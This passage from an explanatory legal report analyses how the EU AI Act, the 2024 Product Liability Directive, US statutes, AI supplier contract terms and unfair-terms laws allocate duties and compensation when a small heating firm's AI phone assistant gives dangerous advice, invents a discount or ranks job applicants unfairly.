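If the firm has reason to think that the ranking presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the ranking and tell both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Age discrimination could count as a serious incident, because the term covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The firm would then have to inform the provider immediately, and after that the authority. All this assumes that the firm can turn off the ranking separately. If doing so also turned off the phone line, the owner would be under pressure to decide that the risk was less serious.

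**Logs.** The firm must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In a bundled service the supplier usually holds them, so the client may have none to keep. The provider must keep the logs it controls, but Article 26 does not entitle the client to copies. If a rejected applicant complains, the heating firm may have to ask the supplier for the record of the firm's own hiring decision.

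Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so the heating firm should tell every applicant about the ranking. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that affects them at work, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. This would matter for the firm if existing staff applied for a promotion. If an automatic update switches on such a feature, the firm cannot give notice beforehand. The best solution would be for the supplier to deliver these features switched off.

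The firm must also cooperate with the authorities. It would not normally have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because for recruitment the Act requires one only from public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

A firm must also be able to prove what it did. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are providers or deployers and then stop. It argues that small firms will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. For the heating firm, a page or two recording who checked the rankings, when, and what they told the supplier would probably be enough.

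### When a client becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can take on all of a provider's duties. These include a quality management system, a formal assessment of the system's compliance, CE marking and usually registration, none of which a heating firm could realistically handle. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on an existing high-risk system. A heating firm that presented the ranking to applicants as its own branded recruitment tool would risk becoming the provider. A telecoms company that resold somebody else's recruitment tool under its own brand would more clearly become the provider, and the original developer would stop being the provider of that system. The Act lets contracts allocate the obligations differently, so the two companies could agree that the original developer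 will carry them out. Assigning responsibility by brand ignores who controls the system, but a client can at least see the brand, unlike the standing instructions.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Choosing among the supplier's options should not count, since the supplier planned for those choices.

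Small firms are most likely to be affected by the rule on changing a system's purpose. If a company changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, the company becomes its provider. For example, if the heating firm's owner sets up a general office assistant to rank CVs, although its maker never offered it for recruitment, a literal reading of the rule may make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. If an outside IT company built the tool and sold it under its own name, that company would be the likelier provider. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Out-Law, points out that classification decisions can therefore affect the whole chain.

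The original provider must then help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and a client that didn't read that sentence would have a provider's obligations without the documents needed to meet them.

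Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Openly licensed tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office may publish free template terms for these agreements.

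These terms protect the supplier in its dealings with the model developer. The Act does not prescribe a similar contract between the supplier and its client. The provider of a high-risk system gives its client instructions for use, but the client does not get the contract terms that DORA guarantees to banks.

Much of this remains open to interpretation. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the value chain and substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

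### When the supplier's update adds the high-risk use

In failure C, the supplier's update added the ranking, so the heating firm did not modify the assistant. The supplier was already the assistant's provider, and it became the provider of a high-risk system when it offered the assistant for recruitment. The heating firm became the deployer of that system when it started to use the rankings. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority could ask the supplier how it had tested for bias, and ask the heating firm who had been in charge of the scores and what it had told applicants, and neither could avoid answering by blaming the other.

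The outcome could change if the supplier added a disclaimer to its instructions that described the ranking as experimental and prohibited its use in hiring. The supplier could then argue that recruitment was never the intended purpose, and that the heating firm had changed the purpose and become the provider. The argument should fail if the supplier's advertising showed a manager picking candidates from a ranked list, because promotional material also counts towards the intended purpose. It might succeed if the supplier advertised more carefully.

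If the update went out in 2026, neither company has high-risk duties yet, and they might still have none after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union explains that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so even a client that signs up in 2028 could receive an exempt system.

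The exemption covers operators, a term that includes deployers, so the heating firm would be exempt from Article 26 too. Rejected applicants would lose their right under that article to be told about the ranking. A supplier that changes its service every few weeks might soon lose the exemption, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change in design. Suppliers also have a reason to launch recruitment features before the deadline and then avoid improving them.

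### Fines, and who benefits from the relief for small firms

A firm that breaches the transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The same limits apply to a deployer that breaches Article 26, which is on the list of punishable duties reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Since July 2026 they have also applied to breaches of the Article 25 duties to cooperate and to have written agreements. The maximum is the higher of the two limits for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. If the heating firm turned over €1.5 million, its maximum fine would be €45,000. The literacy duty is not on the list of punishable duties, so penalties for breaching it depend on national law.

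The lower ceiling is the most valuable relief that the heating firm gets. Most of the other measures help companies that build AI systems.

| Relief for small firms | Helps providers | Helps deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | No |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | No |
| Simplified quality management for independent small firms | Yes | No |
| Priority access to the AI Office's "sandbox", a supervised test environment | Yes | Rarely |
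| Softer literacy duty, with published examples | Yes | Yes |
| Lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes |

Article 26 has no exemption for small deployers. Some of its wording is flexible, since it asks for "appropriate" measures and limits some duties to what the deployer controls. Otherwise a firm of twelve has the same duties as a multinational with a recruitment department. This seems fair for the duty to inform applicants, which takes almost no effort and matters just as much to someone a small firm rejects. It is harder to defend for human oversight, because the heating firm has only its owner to do it, while a large employer can assign a specialist.

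The provider's relief may help clients indirectly by making compliance cheaper for small suppliers. But exempting a supplier from a document, or letting it simplify one, gives the client no more information, and most of the entries in the last column of the Article 26 table are information.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute instead exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from running a risk management programme, carrying out impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. To qualify, a firm had to avoid training the system on its own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and make the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. Small firms still had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and they had to tell people about the system. Because a small client usually knows only what the developer tells it, the statute relied mainly on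 the developer's documents.

Colorado changed its law in 2026, so the 2024 exemption may no longer protect a small firm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes the 2026 law's relative-fault rule, which could protect a small deployer regardless of how many people it employs, because a firm that did little wrong would owe little.

### Duties without compensation

The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets authorities punish those that breach them, but it does not make the supplier or the client pay the person who was harmed. A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and, once the high-risk rules cover the ranking, may also ask the heating firm to explain the ranking's part in the decision. The authority might then fine the supplier, the firm or both, but the applicant would not receive any of the money.

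Affected people have to rely on other laws for compensation, such as those on discrimination or the EU's Product Liability Directive. A breach of the AI Act might help them prove their case, but the caller in failure A may have no breach to cite. If the assistant told her at the start of the call that it was an AI, and the firm had given its staff some training, both companies may have fully complied with the Act.

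## Compensation law for people harmed by software

The injured caller may be able to claim compensation even if nobody broke the AI Act. From 9 December 2026, a new EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm caused by defective software, so they must pay even if they were careful. The directive replaces one from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

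The banking rules hold the client responsible, whereas this directive places liability mostly on the companies that made the product. This roughly matches the conclusion of the economic arguments. But the directive covers only a few kinds of harm, and it may not cover bad advice.

### Which harms count

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) allows only individuals to claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. If the gas in failure A exploded and wrecked both the caller's kitchen and the heating firm's van outside, the directive could cover the kitchen but not the van. The directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

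The directive doesn't cover Failure B, because a customer who doesn't get a promised discount has suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury or damage to property. The same exclusion applies to much larger sums. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. A customer whose agent then emptied the account could not use the directive to get the money back.

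Most of the harm in failure C is also not covered. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, list discrimination among the harms that do not trigger liability "by themselves". That wording leaves a slim chance of a claim for an applicant who develops medically recognised depression after a rejection. She would have to show that the ranking was unsafe and that it made her ill, so she would almost certainly do better under discrimination law.

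### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software is a product under the directive however the customer gets it, including as an online service for a monthly fee. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it developed, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. According to the recitals, the "provider" of an AI system under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer.

The heating firm's supplier is therefore a manufacturer. A telecoms company that put its own brand on somebody else's AI receptionist could also be a manufacturer, alongside the company that built it. The model developer may be liable as the maker of a component, but only if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. It has a defence if the fault lay in the supplier's design. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's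 authorised representative.

The heating firm is probably none of these. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In his view, using the software doesn't make her its manufacturer, though she is still liable under the older rules for mistakes in her letters. The heating firm's assistant answers in the firm's name, but callers would take that as the name of the business they rang, not of the software's maker. Filling in the supplier's settings page shouldn't make the firm a manufacturer either, because the supplier authorised those changes.

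A caller's argument that the firm is a "distributor" looks weak, because the firm uses the assistant to run its own business. The argument would rest on the directive's definition of supplying a product, which includes offering it for use free of charge. Even a distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. An owner who gets such a request can avoid this liability by naming either one in time.

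### Updates and continuing control

A software supplier usually can't escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, as the maker of a kettle can. The supplier keeps control of the product for as long as it can send updates, so it remains liable for defects that come from its updates, from connected services under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the assistant handled gas calls well until the supplier switched to a cheaper model in March, the supplier is liable for harm the assistant caused by mishandling them in April.

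The supplier could still try to prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be difficult in failure A, since one test call about a smell of gas would have revealed the defect. The defence isn't available everywhere, because the directive lets countries keep or introduce exceptions. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation.

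### Is wrong advice a defect?

In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the Kronen-Zeitung, recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* explains that the column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on for three hours, had a severe skin reaction and asked for €4,400, according to Courthouse News.

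A woman who sought compensation over wrong health advice in a printed newspaper lost her case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that such advice does not make the newspaper a defective product. The court treated the advice as a service, unrelated to the paper it was printed on. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by a barristers' chambers, explains that a defect must be in the product's inherent characteristics.

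*Krone* was decided under the old directive, but the new one keeps a similar distinction. Its recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The supplier in failure A could argue that the caller is in the same position as the newspaper's reader, because the phone service worked and the harm came from the content of the advice. If a human receptionist had given the same advice, nobody would look for a defective product. The supplier could add that if every harmful sentence counts as a defect, the maker of a general chatbot becomes strictly liable for bad answers on any subject.

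The caller can make a good case that the newspaper is different, because its ink and paper would have been the same if the column had said "minutes". The assistant generates its own answers, using a model and instructions that the supplier chose, and the heating firm pays for it to answer callers. A tendency to treat gas leaks as routine faults is therefore a characteristic of the software.

She can also draw on other recitals. They treat live traffic data as a component of a navigation system, although bad traffic data mostly causes harm by misinforming the driver. They also mention smoke alarms, which protect people only by warning them. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

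Her lawyer might do better still to say little about the advice and focus on what the software did. The assistant booked a gas leak as an ordinary visit and failed to transfer the call, while the newspaper's reader had no similar actions to complain about.

The answer may depend on which version of failure A occurred:

| What happened | Is the software defective? |
|---|---|
| The assistant recognised the leak, but its transfer function failed | Almost certainly |
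| The standing instructions left out gas, so it booked a routine visit | Probably |
| The model made up the advice to wait | Probably, though *Krone* gives the supplier an argument |
| It read out the firm's "next working day" page word for word | Doubtful, as this is closest to the newspaper |
| It transferred the call and the engineer slept through it | No |

The caller seems to have the better argument in the second and third rows. The new directive expressly includes AI systems, and it would be odd if it then excluded the main thing that many of them produce. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result in *Krone* but not with all of the court's arguments. Still, no court has applied the new directive to an AI assistant, and a supplier facing an £80,000 claim has good reason to dispute this in court.

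### Proving the claim

The caller has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, which for a heating firm's assistant include calls about gas. They would give some weight to a recorded warning that AI makes mistakes, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

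A transcript would show what the assistant told the caller but not why. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's standing instructions, its settings that evening and any test results. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, so the caller could learn more about the assistant than the heating firm ever knew.

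These disclosure rules cover the parties to the case. If the caller sues only the supplier and the heating firm holds a record she needs, she has to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

The directive also tells courts to presume some things in the claimant's favour, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

| What the caller shows | What the court presumes | Use in failure A |
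|---|---|---|
| The supplier failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | Makes it risky to hide the instructions |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Probably little, since the AI Act's safety rules don't cover the assistant |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | A defect | Arguable |
| A defect, and harm of a kind it typically causes | The causal link | Helpful once she has proved the defect |
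| Excessive difficulty in proving her case, and a likely defect or causal link | The defect, the link or both | Helpful if nobody can explain the model's answer |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Telling a caller to wait until morning with a gas leak seems about as obvious a malfunction, but the supplier would reply that the software was working normally. The last row may therefore matter most, because under it the caller would not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

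Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted this last presumption in less demanding language, which could make it easier to use there. The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are lawful.

### Who pays, and who pays in the end

If several companies are liable, the caller can claim the whole sum from any one of them. She could claim the full £80,000 from the supplier, which would then have to recover a share from the model developer. The supplier owes her the full sum even if the heating firm's website contributed to the accident. It might owe less if she was careless herself, for instance by ignoring a recorded message that gave the gas emergency number.

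No contract or national law can cap what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive. The £6,000 cap in the heating firm's contract therefore doesn't affect the caller's claim against the supplier. In the earlier economic example, the cap removed the supplier's reason to test, but liability to callers restores it, as long as they sue the supplier and not the heating firm.

The heating firm could still end up paying. The caller keeps any claim she has against it under ordinary national law, such as one for negligence, and the cap might then limit what the firm could recover from the supplier. The directive's own right of recourse covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, but probably not a client.

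There may be a way round this, because the directive lets someone who has legally taken over the injured person's rights bring the claim in her place. If national law allowed it, the firm or its insurer could pay the caller and then claim against the supplier as she could have. It is unclear whether the cap would apply to such a claim, because the ban on caps protects "the injured person".

The supplier might also pay the caller and then demand a contribution from the heating firm for its misleading web page, if national law permits that. A cap on what the supplier owes would not protect the firm, because the firm would be the one paying.

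As with the AI Act, the directive's relief for small businesses goes to those that make software. A small company that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't try to recover from the supplier any compensation it has paid. The directive has no similar provision for a small company that only uses the product, and it doesn't require suppliers to buy insurance. If every liable company is insolvent, countries may compensate victims through a special scheme but aren't required to.

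The time limits help a caller who has never heard of the supplier. She has three years to sue, starting only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. But her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

### When and where the directive applies

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. For physical goods, the date normally depends on the individual item, so a boiler sold in 2027 is covered even if the model is ten years old. That test is hard to apply to an online assistant shared by hundreds of clients that first went on sale in, say, October 2026.

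A substantial modification can turn an old product into a new one. Unless product safety rules set another test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. The update that let the assistant rank job applicants changed its purpose, but a court might not regard age discrimination as a hazard in this sense. A new model that started making up safety advice would be a stronger example.

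Countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late in preparing. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

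For the purposes of EU law, the heating firm is in Ireland, which was among the seven. If Ireland's law is late, the caller can't rely on the directive alone against the supplier, because a directive does not itself create duties between private parties. She would have to use existing Irish law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also, in principle, seek compensation from the state for the delay. Northern Ireland has to implement the directive too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK does not.

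### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, partly to help with harms like failure C. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. A rejected applicant would still have needed a right to compensation under national law, but her case would have been easier to prove.

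The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law to also cover AI testing and development.

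On the other side, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the Act enough to deal with autonomous agents. The division isn't entirely along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

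The AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, so it can't fill a gap in compensation law, though Kokalari has a point about adding rules before the existing ones have started. Van Sparrentak's comparison is less helpful than it sounds, because the new product directive already treats software much like a phone charger. The directive still has gaps. A company can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which could protect a developer whose experimental agent does damage during a test. A business hacked by such an agent could not claim under the directive at all.

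Much of the current debate is about incidents of that kind, and a law written for them might do little for the heating firm's customers. For failure C, the more useful part of the old proposal would be its help with evidence, especially if it let applicants see how the supplier had tested the ranking.

### The American approach

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If failure A happened in California, neither the supplier nor the heating firm could use that defence, but each could still argue that the harm was not foreseeable or that the other was more at fault. The law creates no new right to compensation, so the caller would still need an ordinary legal claim.

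The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This might give an injured caller a claim against the model developer, a company that neither she nor the heating firm had dealt with. But the phrase "unintended actions against third parties" applies more clearly to an agent that breaks into somebody's computer than to one that tells a caller to wait until morning.

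## Supplier contracts and insurance policies

Product liability law stops the supplier from limiting what it owes the injured caller, but if she claims against the heating firm instead, the firm has to rely on its contract with the supplier and its own insurance. Both are less dependable than an owner might expect, because suppliers promise little and, since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding AI from the policies small firms usually carry.

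### How often suppliers cap, disclaim and promise

The most useful figures come from TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI suppliers' contracts from TermScout's database with the wider software market.

| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | Wider software market |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
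| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | No figure |
| Claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts, so AI suppliers differ mainly in promising less. This may hurt a client more than a cap does, because a cap only limits how much the client can recover, while a client whose supplier promised nothing about performance may have no claim at all. The figures also imply that at least half of the AI contracts capped the supplier's liability but not the customer's.

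Mack does not state how many AI contracts were in the sample or when they were in force. The percentages show how common caps are but not how large, so they don't support Mack's statement that AI suppliers often set caps below industry norms. According to TermScout's *Contract Clause Database*, the company reviews the agreements suppliers post online, and order forms may contain other terms. This matters less for a twelve-person heating firm than for a bank, because a firm that small will usually get the online version.

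ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for Lawful Use of AI Outputs* finds the same type of clause on 284 of the 352 platforms it tracks. This larger count is less informative because the examples include Tinder's disclaimer of responsibility for what its members post.

### How each level passes the risk down

The heating firm's supplier is a customer of larger companies, which write their terms mainly to protect themselves. In their 2025 commercial terms, the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic both capped their liability at roughly twelve months' fees and left customers to judge whether an answer was fit for use. A supplier that pays a developer £50,000 a year could therefore recover at most about that much, however many callers were given wrong information.

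A supplier that rents its model through Amazon's cloud also accepts the AWS Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025. Under the policy, customers and their end users are "responsible for all decisions made, advice given" and actions taken on the basis of the service, and customers must comply with the EU AI Act. The policy also requires customers to test the AI and put suitable human oversight in place when it makes "consequential decisions", which include those affecting health, safety or hiring. A supplier that never tested the AI on a gas call, or never checked its ranking of job applicants, may well have breached the policy. But the agreement is between the supplier and AWS, so the heating firm and the caller could not normally enforce it.

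Companies that sell finished products have started to add their own AI clauses. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects examples from 2026. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes and picked striking cases, so its list shows how far some companies go but not how common these clauses are. ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI, accepts no liability under its image and video terms for anything an outside provider's model generates. Docker, a software company, disclaims liability for what an AI agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker's customers must also defend it against other people's claims and cover its losses, whereas vendors usually indemnify their customers.

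Splunk, which sells monitoring software, accepts more liability. According to PromptArmor's reading of its terms, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features, for gross negligence and for breaking its explicit obligations, while customers must review and approve what its agents do. A heating firm would be much better off with a supplier that accepted liability for defects, but it could not review an agent's answers on a phone call before the caller heard them.

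The heating firm has nobody to pass the risk to, because its callers have usually not agreed to any terms when they ring. A recorded message asking them to accept the risk of AI errors would not protect the firm from claims for injury caused by its negligence, because British law does not let a business exclude that liability to consumers. EU law treats such terms similarly.

### JPMorgan's terms for customers' agents

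JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* cover AI that customers bring with them. Anyone who uses, allows, enables or causes the deployment of an AI agent on the bank's systems is responsible for its errors, including when it misreads an instruction or "exceeds the authority you gave it". The terms are broader than October's warning about sharing login details, which concerned one way of losing money.

If the heating firm's assistant gained a feature that pays invoices and paid a parts dealer £4,000 twice, the firm would bear the loss under these terms if the dealer had gone bankrupt. The supplier also "enabled" the agent, but the bank would have to show that the supplier had accepted the terms to hold it to them. The terms preserve any legal duties the bank owes its clients, but this helps a consumer more than a heating firm, because the American rules on unauthorised electronic transfers protect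 consumers.

PromptArmor objects that some of the conditions are impossible to meet. One requires an agent to always answer truthfully when asked whether it is human, and nobody can guarantee that a language model will. A customer could break the terms without being careless. Still, JPMorgan's clause is easier to defend than Docker's, because the bank did not choose the agent and cannot see its instructions, whereas Docker's disclaimer also covers AI capabilities that Docker itself provides.

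### What the heating firm would recover

These figures, again invented, show the effect of the clauses. Failure A costs the heating firm £80,000. In failure B, the assistant promises 40 callers a £90 discount each, and the firm honours them all at a cost of £3,600. In failure C, a rejected applicant wins £15,000. The £6,000 cap applies throughout. In the last column, the contract also disclaims accuracy and makes the client responsible for checking what the assistant says.

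| What went wrong | Firm's loss | Recovery with a cap only | Recovery with a cap and a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the supplier's instructions left out gas | £80,000 | £6,000 | Possibly nothing |
| B: the model invented the discount | £3,600 | Up to £3,600 | Probably nothing |
| B: the client left an old discount in the settings | £3,600 | Nothing | Nothing |
| C: the supplier's scoring instructions favoured recent qualifications | £15,000 | £6,000 | Possibly nothing |

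(The second and third columns of figures assume that no law strikes out the terms, and that the firm can prove the supplier broke a promise, such as one to take reasonable care.)

In failure B the loss is below the cap, so the outcome depends on the disclaimer. In failure A the disclaimer and the cap both matter. If only the cap were removed, the firm might be allowed to claim £80,000 but have no promise to base the claim on.

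Small differences in a cap's wording also change how much the firm can recover. Some caps apply to each claim and others to all claims in a year. If this cap applied to all claims in a year and all three failures happened in the same year, the firm would lose £98,600 and recover at most £6,000. Many caps count only the fees a client has paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that signed up four months before the gas call would have paid £2,000, and that would be its limit.

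The indemnities that suppliers offer would not help, because none of the three failures involves intellectual property. According to Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025), a guide to legal practice, American suppliers often accept a "super-cap" for leaks of personal data, usually a multiple of the ordinary cap, but that would not help here either.

An indemnity in the supplier's favour could shift the cost of a product liability claim from the supplier to its customer. Suppose the caller sues the supplier and wins £80,000, as the new EU directive may allow. A contract like Docker's would let the supplier demand that sum from the heating firm. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns that some suppliers use a narrower indemnity, which asks customers to cover claims connected with their "inputs". The heating firm's inputs include the web page that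 promised a reply the next working day, so the supplier might argue that the whole gas claim was connected with that page.

### The suppliers' case for caps

Suppliers have a serious argument for capping their liability, because one mistake can affect many clients at once. A supplier with 300 clients paying £6,000 each takes in £1.8 million a year. If one missing instruction led to an £80,000 injury at each of 30 clients, the supplier would owe £2.4 million. Without a cap, that could close the company and cut off every other client's telephone line.

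They also argue that caps keep prices down. In the earlier example, the expected loss was £400 per client a year when the supplier tested its assistant. Covering that in full would add about 7% to the fee, plus an amount for the insurer's costs and profit. Some owners would willingly pay this, and others would choose the cheaper service and accept the risk. But owners who know little about the risk can't make that choice well, and suppliers who post a single set of terms don't offer it.

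The argument about unforeseen uses is strong for a model developer, which can't predict everything its model will be used for. It is weaker for this supplier, which knew it was connecting the assistant to a heating firm's phone line and could read the transcripts. Mack adds that suppliers find it hard to warrant the accuracy of a probabilistic system. That is a fair reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but the supplier could still promise to test the assistant on emergency calls.

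A higher cap for physical injury, equal to the supplier's insurance coverage, would address most of these concerns. Suppliers already accept something similar for data leaks, where possible losses are also large and hard to predict.

### Laws that can strike out unfair terms

Several legal systems let courts disregard unfair terms in a signed contract between businesses, but they differ greatly in which firms and terms they cover.

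| Law | Who can use it | What it could do to the £6,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Businesses of any size that accept the other side's standard terms | A court may strike it out as unreasonable |
| German Civil Code, sections 305 to 310 | Businesses of any size facing terms they did not individually negotiate | Probably void |
| Australian Consumer Law | Firms with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million, on standard-form contracts | A court may declare it void and fine the supplier |
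| EU Data Act, Article 13 | Businesses of any size that tried and failed to change a term | Usually nothing, because it covers only terms about data |

Suppose first that the heating firm is in Britain. The 1977 Act bans any limit on liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Court of Appeal held in *Thompson v Lohan* (1987) that this ban protects the victim, and that businesses may still arrange between themselves who bears the cost. The ban therefore wouldn't stop the supplier from capping what the firm can recover for failure A, but the cap would have to be reasonable. The supplier would have to prove that it was, judged by what the parties knew or should have known when they signed. Courts consider bargaining power, the alternatives on the market, and whether the supplier could have insured itself.

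Whether a court upholds a liability cap depends heavily on the parties, as two software cases show. In *St Albans v ICL*, a large computer company capped its liability to a council at £100,000 while holding insurance of £50 million, and the courts found the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two experienced companies that had negotiated the deal. The heating firm looks more like the council, but unlike ICL, its supplier could be a small company with modest insurance. The Act also gives less protection against indemnities, because it generally lets one business agree to cover another's liability to outsiders without any test of reasonableness. A British client should therefore worry more about a Docker-style indemnity than about the cap.

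German law is the strictest of the four. Its detailed list of banned clauses formally protects consumers, but courts also use it as a guide for contracts between businesses. Standard terms usually cannot limit liability for negligent injury or gross negligence. For slight carelessness in an essential duty, a supplier may limit its liability only to the foreseeable loss typical of such a contract. A flat cap of twelve months' fees complies with neither rule. German courts remove an excessive clause entirely instead of reducing it to an acceptable level, which leaves the supplier with ordinary unlimited liability.

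In Australia, a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance, causes detriment, and goes further than the stronger party needs to protect its legitimate interests. The law presumes that the term goes too far unless the stronger party proves otherwise. Since November 2023, companies that use or rely on unfair terms have also faced maximum fines of at least A$50 million. A liability cap is not automatically unfair, but the legislation's examples of potentially unfair terms include those that limit one party's right to sue, so a contract that capped only the supplier's liability would be open to challenge. Fines may matter more to a firm of twelve people than the right to go to court, because a regulator can act for thousands of small clients at once.

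If the heating firm is in Ireland, the Data Act applies to it. For contracts signed after 12 September 2025, unfair terms about data access, data use, or liability for breaching data obligations do not bind a business if the supplier imposed them. A term counts as imposed only if the owner tried to negotiate it, so an email asking for a change is worth sending even if the supplier will refuse. Bad advice about gas does not breach a data obligation, so Article 13 would not affect the general liability cap. The Act might still help the firm get evidence, because it presumes that a term is unfair if it stops a client from obtaining a copy of data the client provided or generated, which arguably includes the firm's call records. Irish law has no general test of reasonableness for service contracts between businesses, so the same firm might recover much more in Munich than in Cork.

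### Model clauses

Clients can use published terms instead of writing their own. Business Law Today (2024), an American Bar Association magazine, sets out an AI addendum in which the supplier vouches for the system's performance, accuracy and compliance with the law, and indemnifies the client for certain liabilities. The addendum covers almost everything TermScout found missing from AI contracts, so many suppliers would refuse it.

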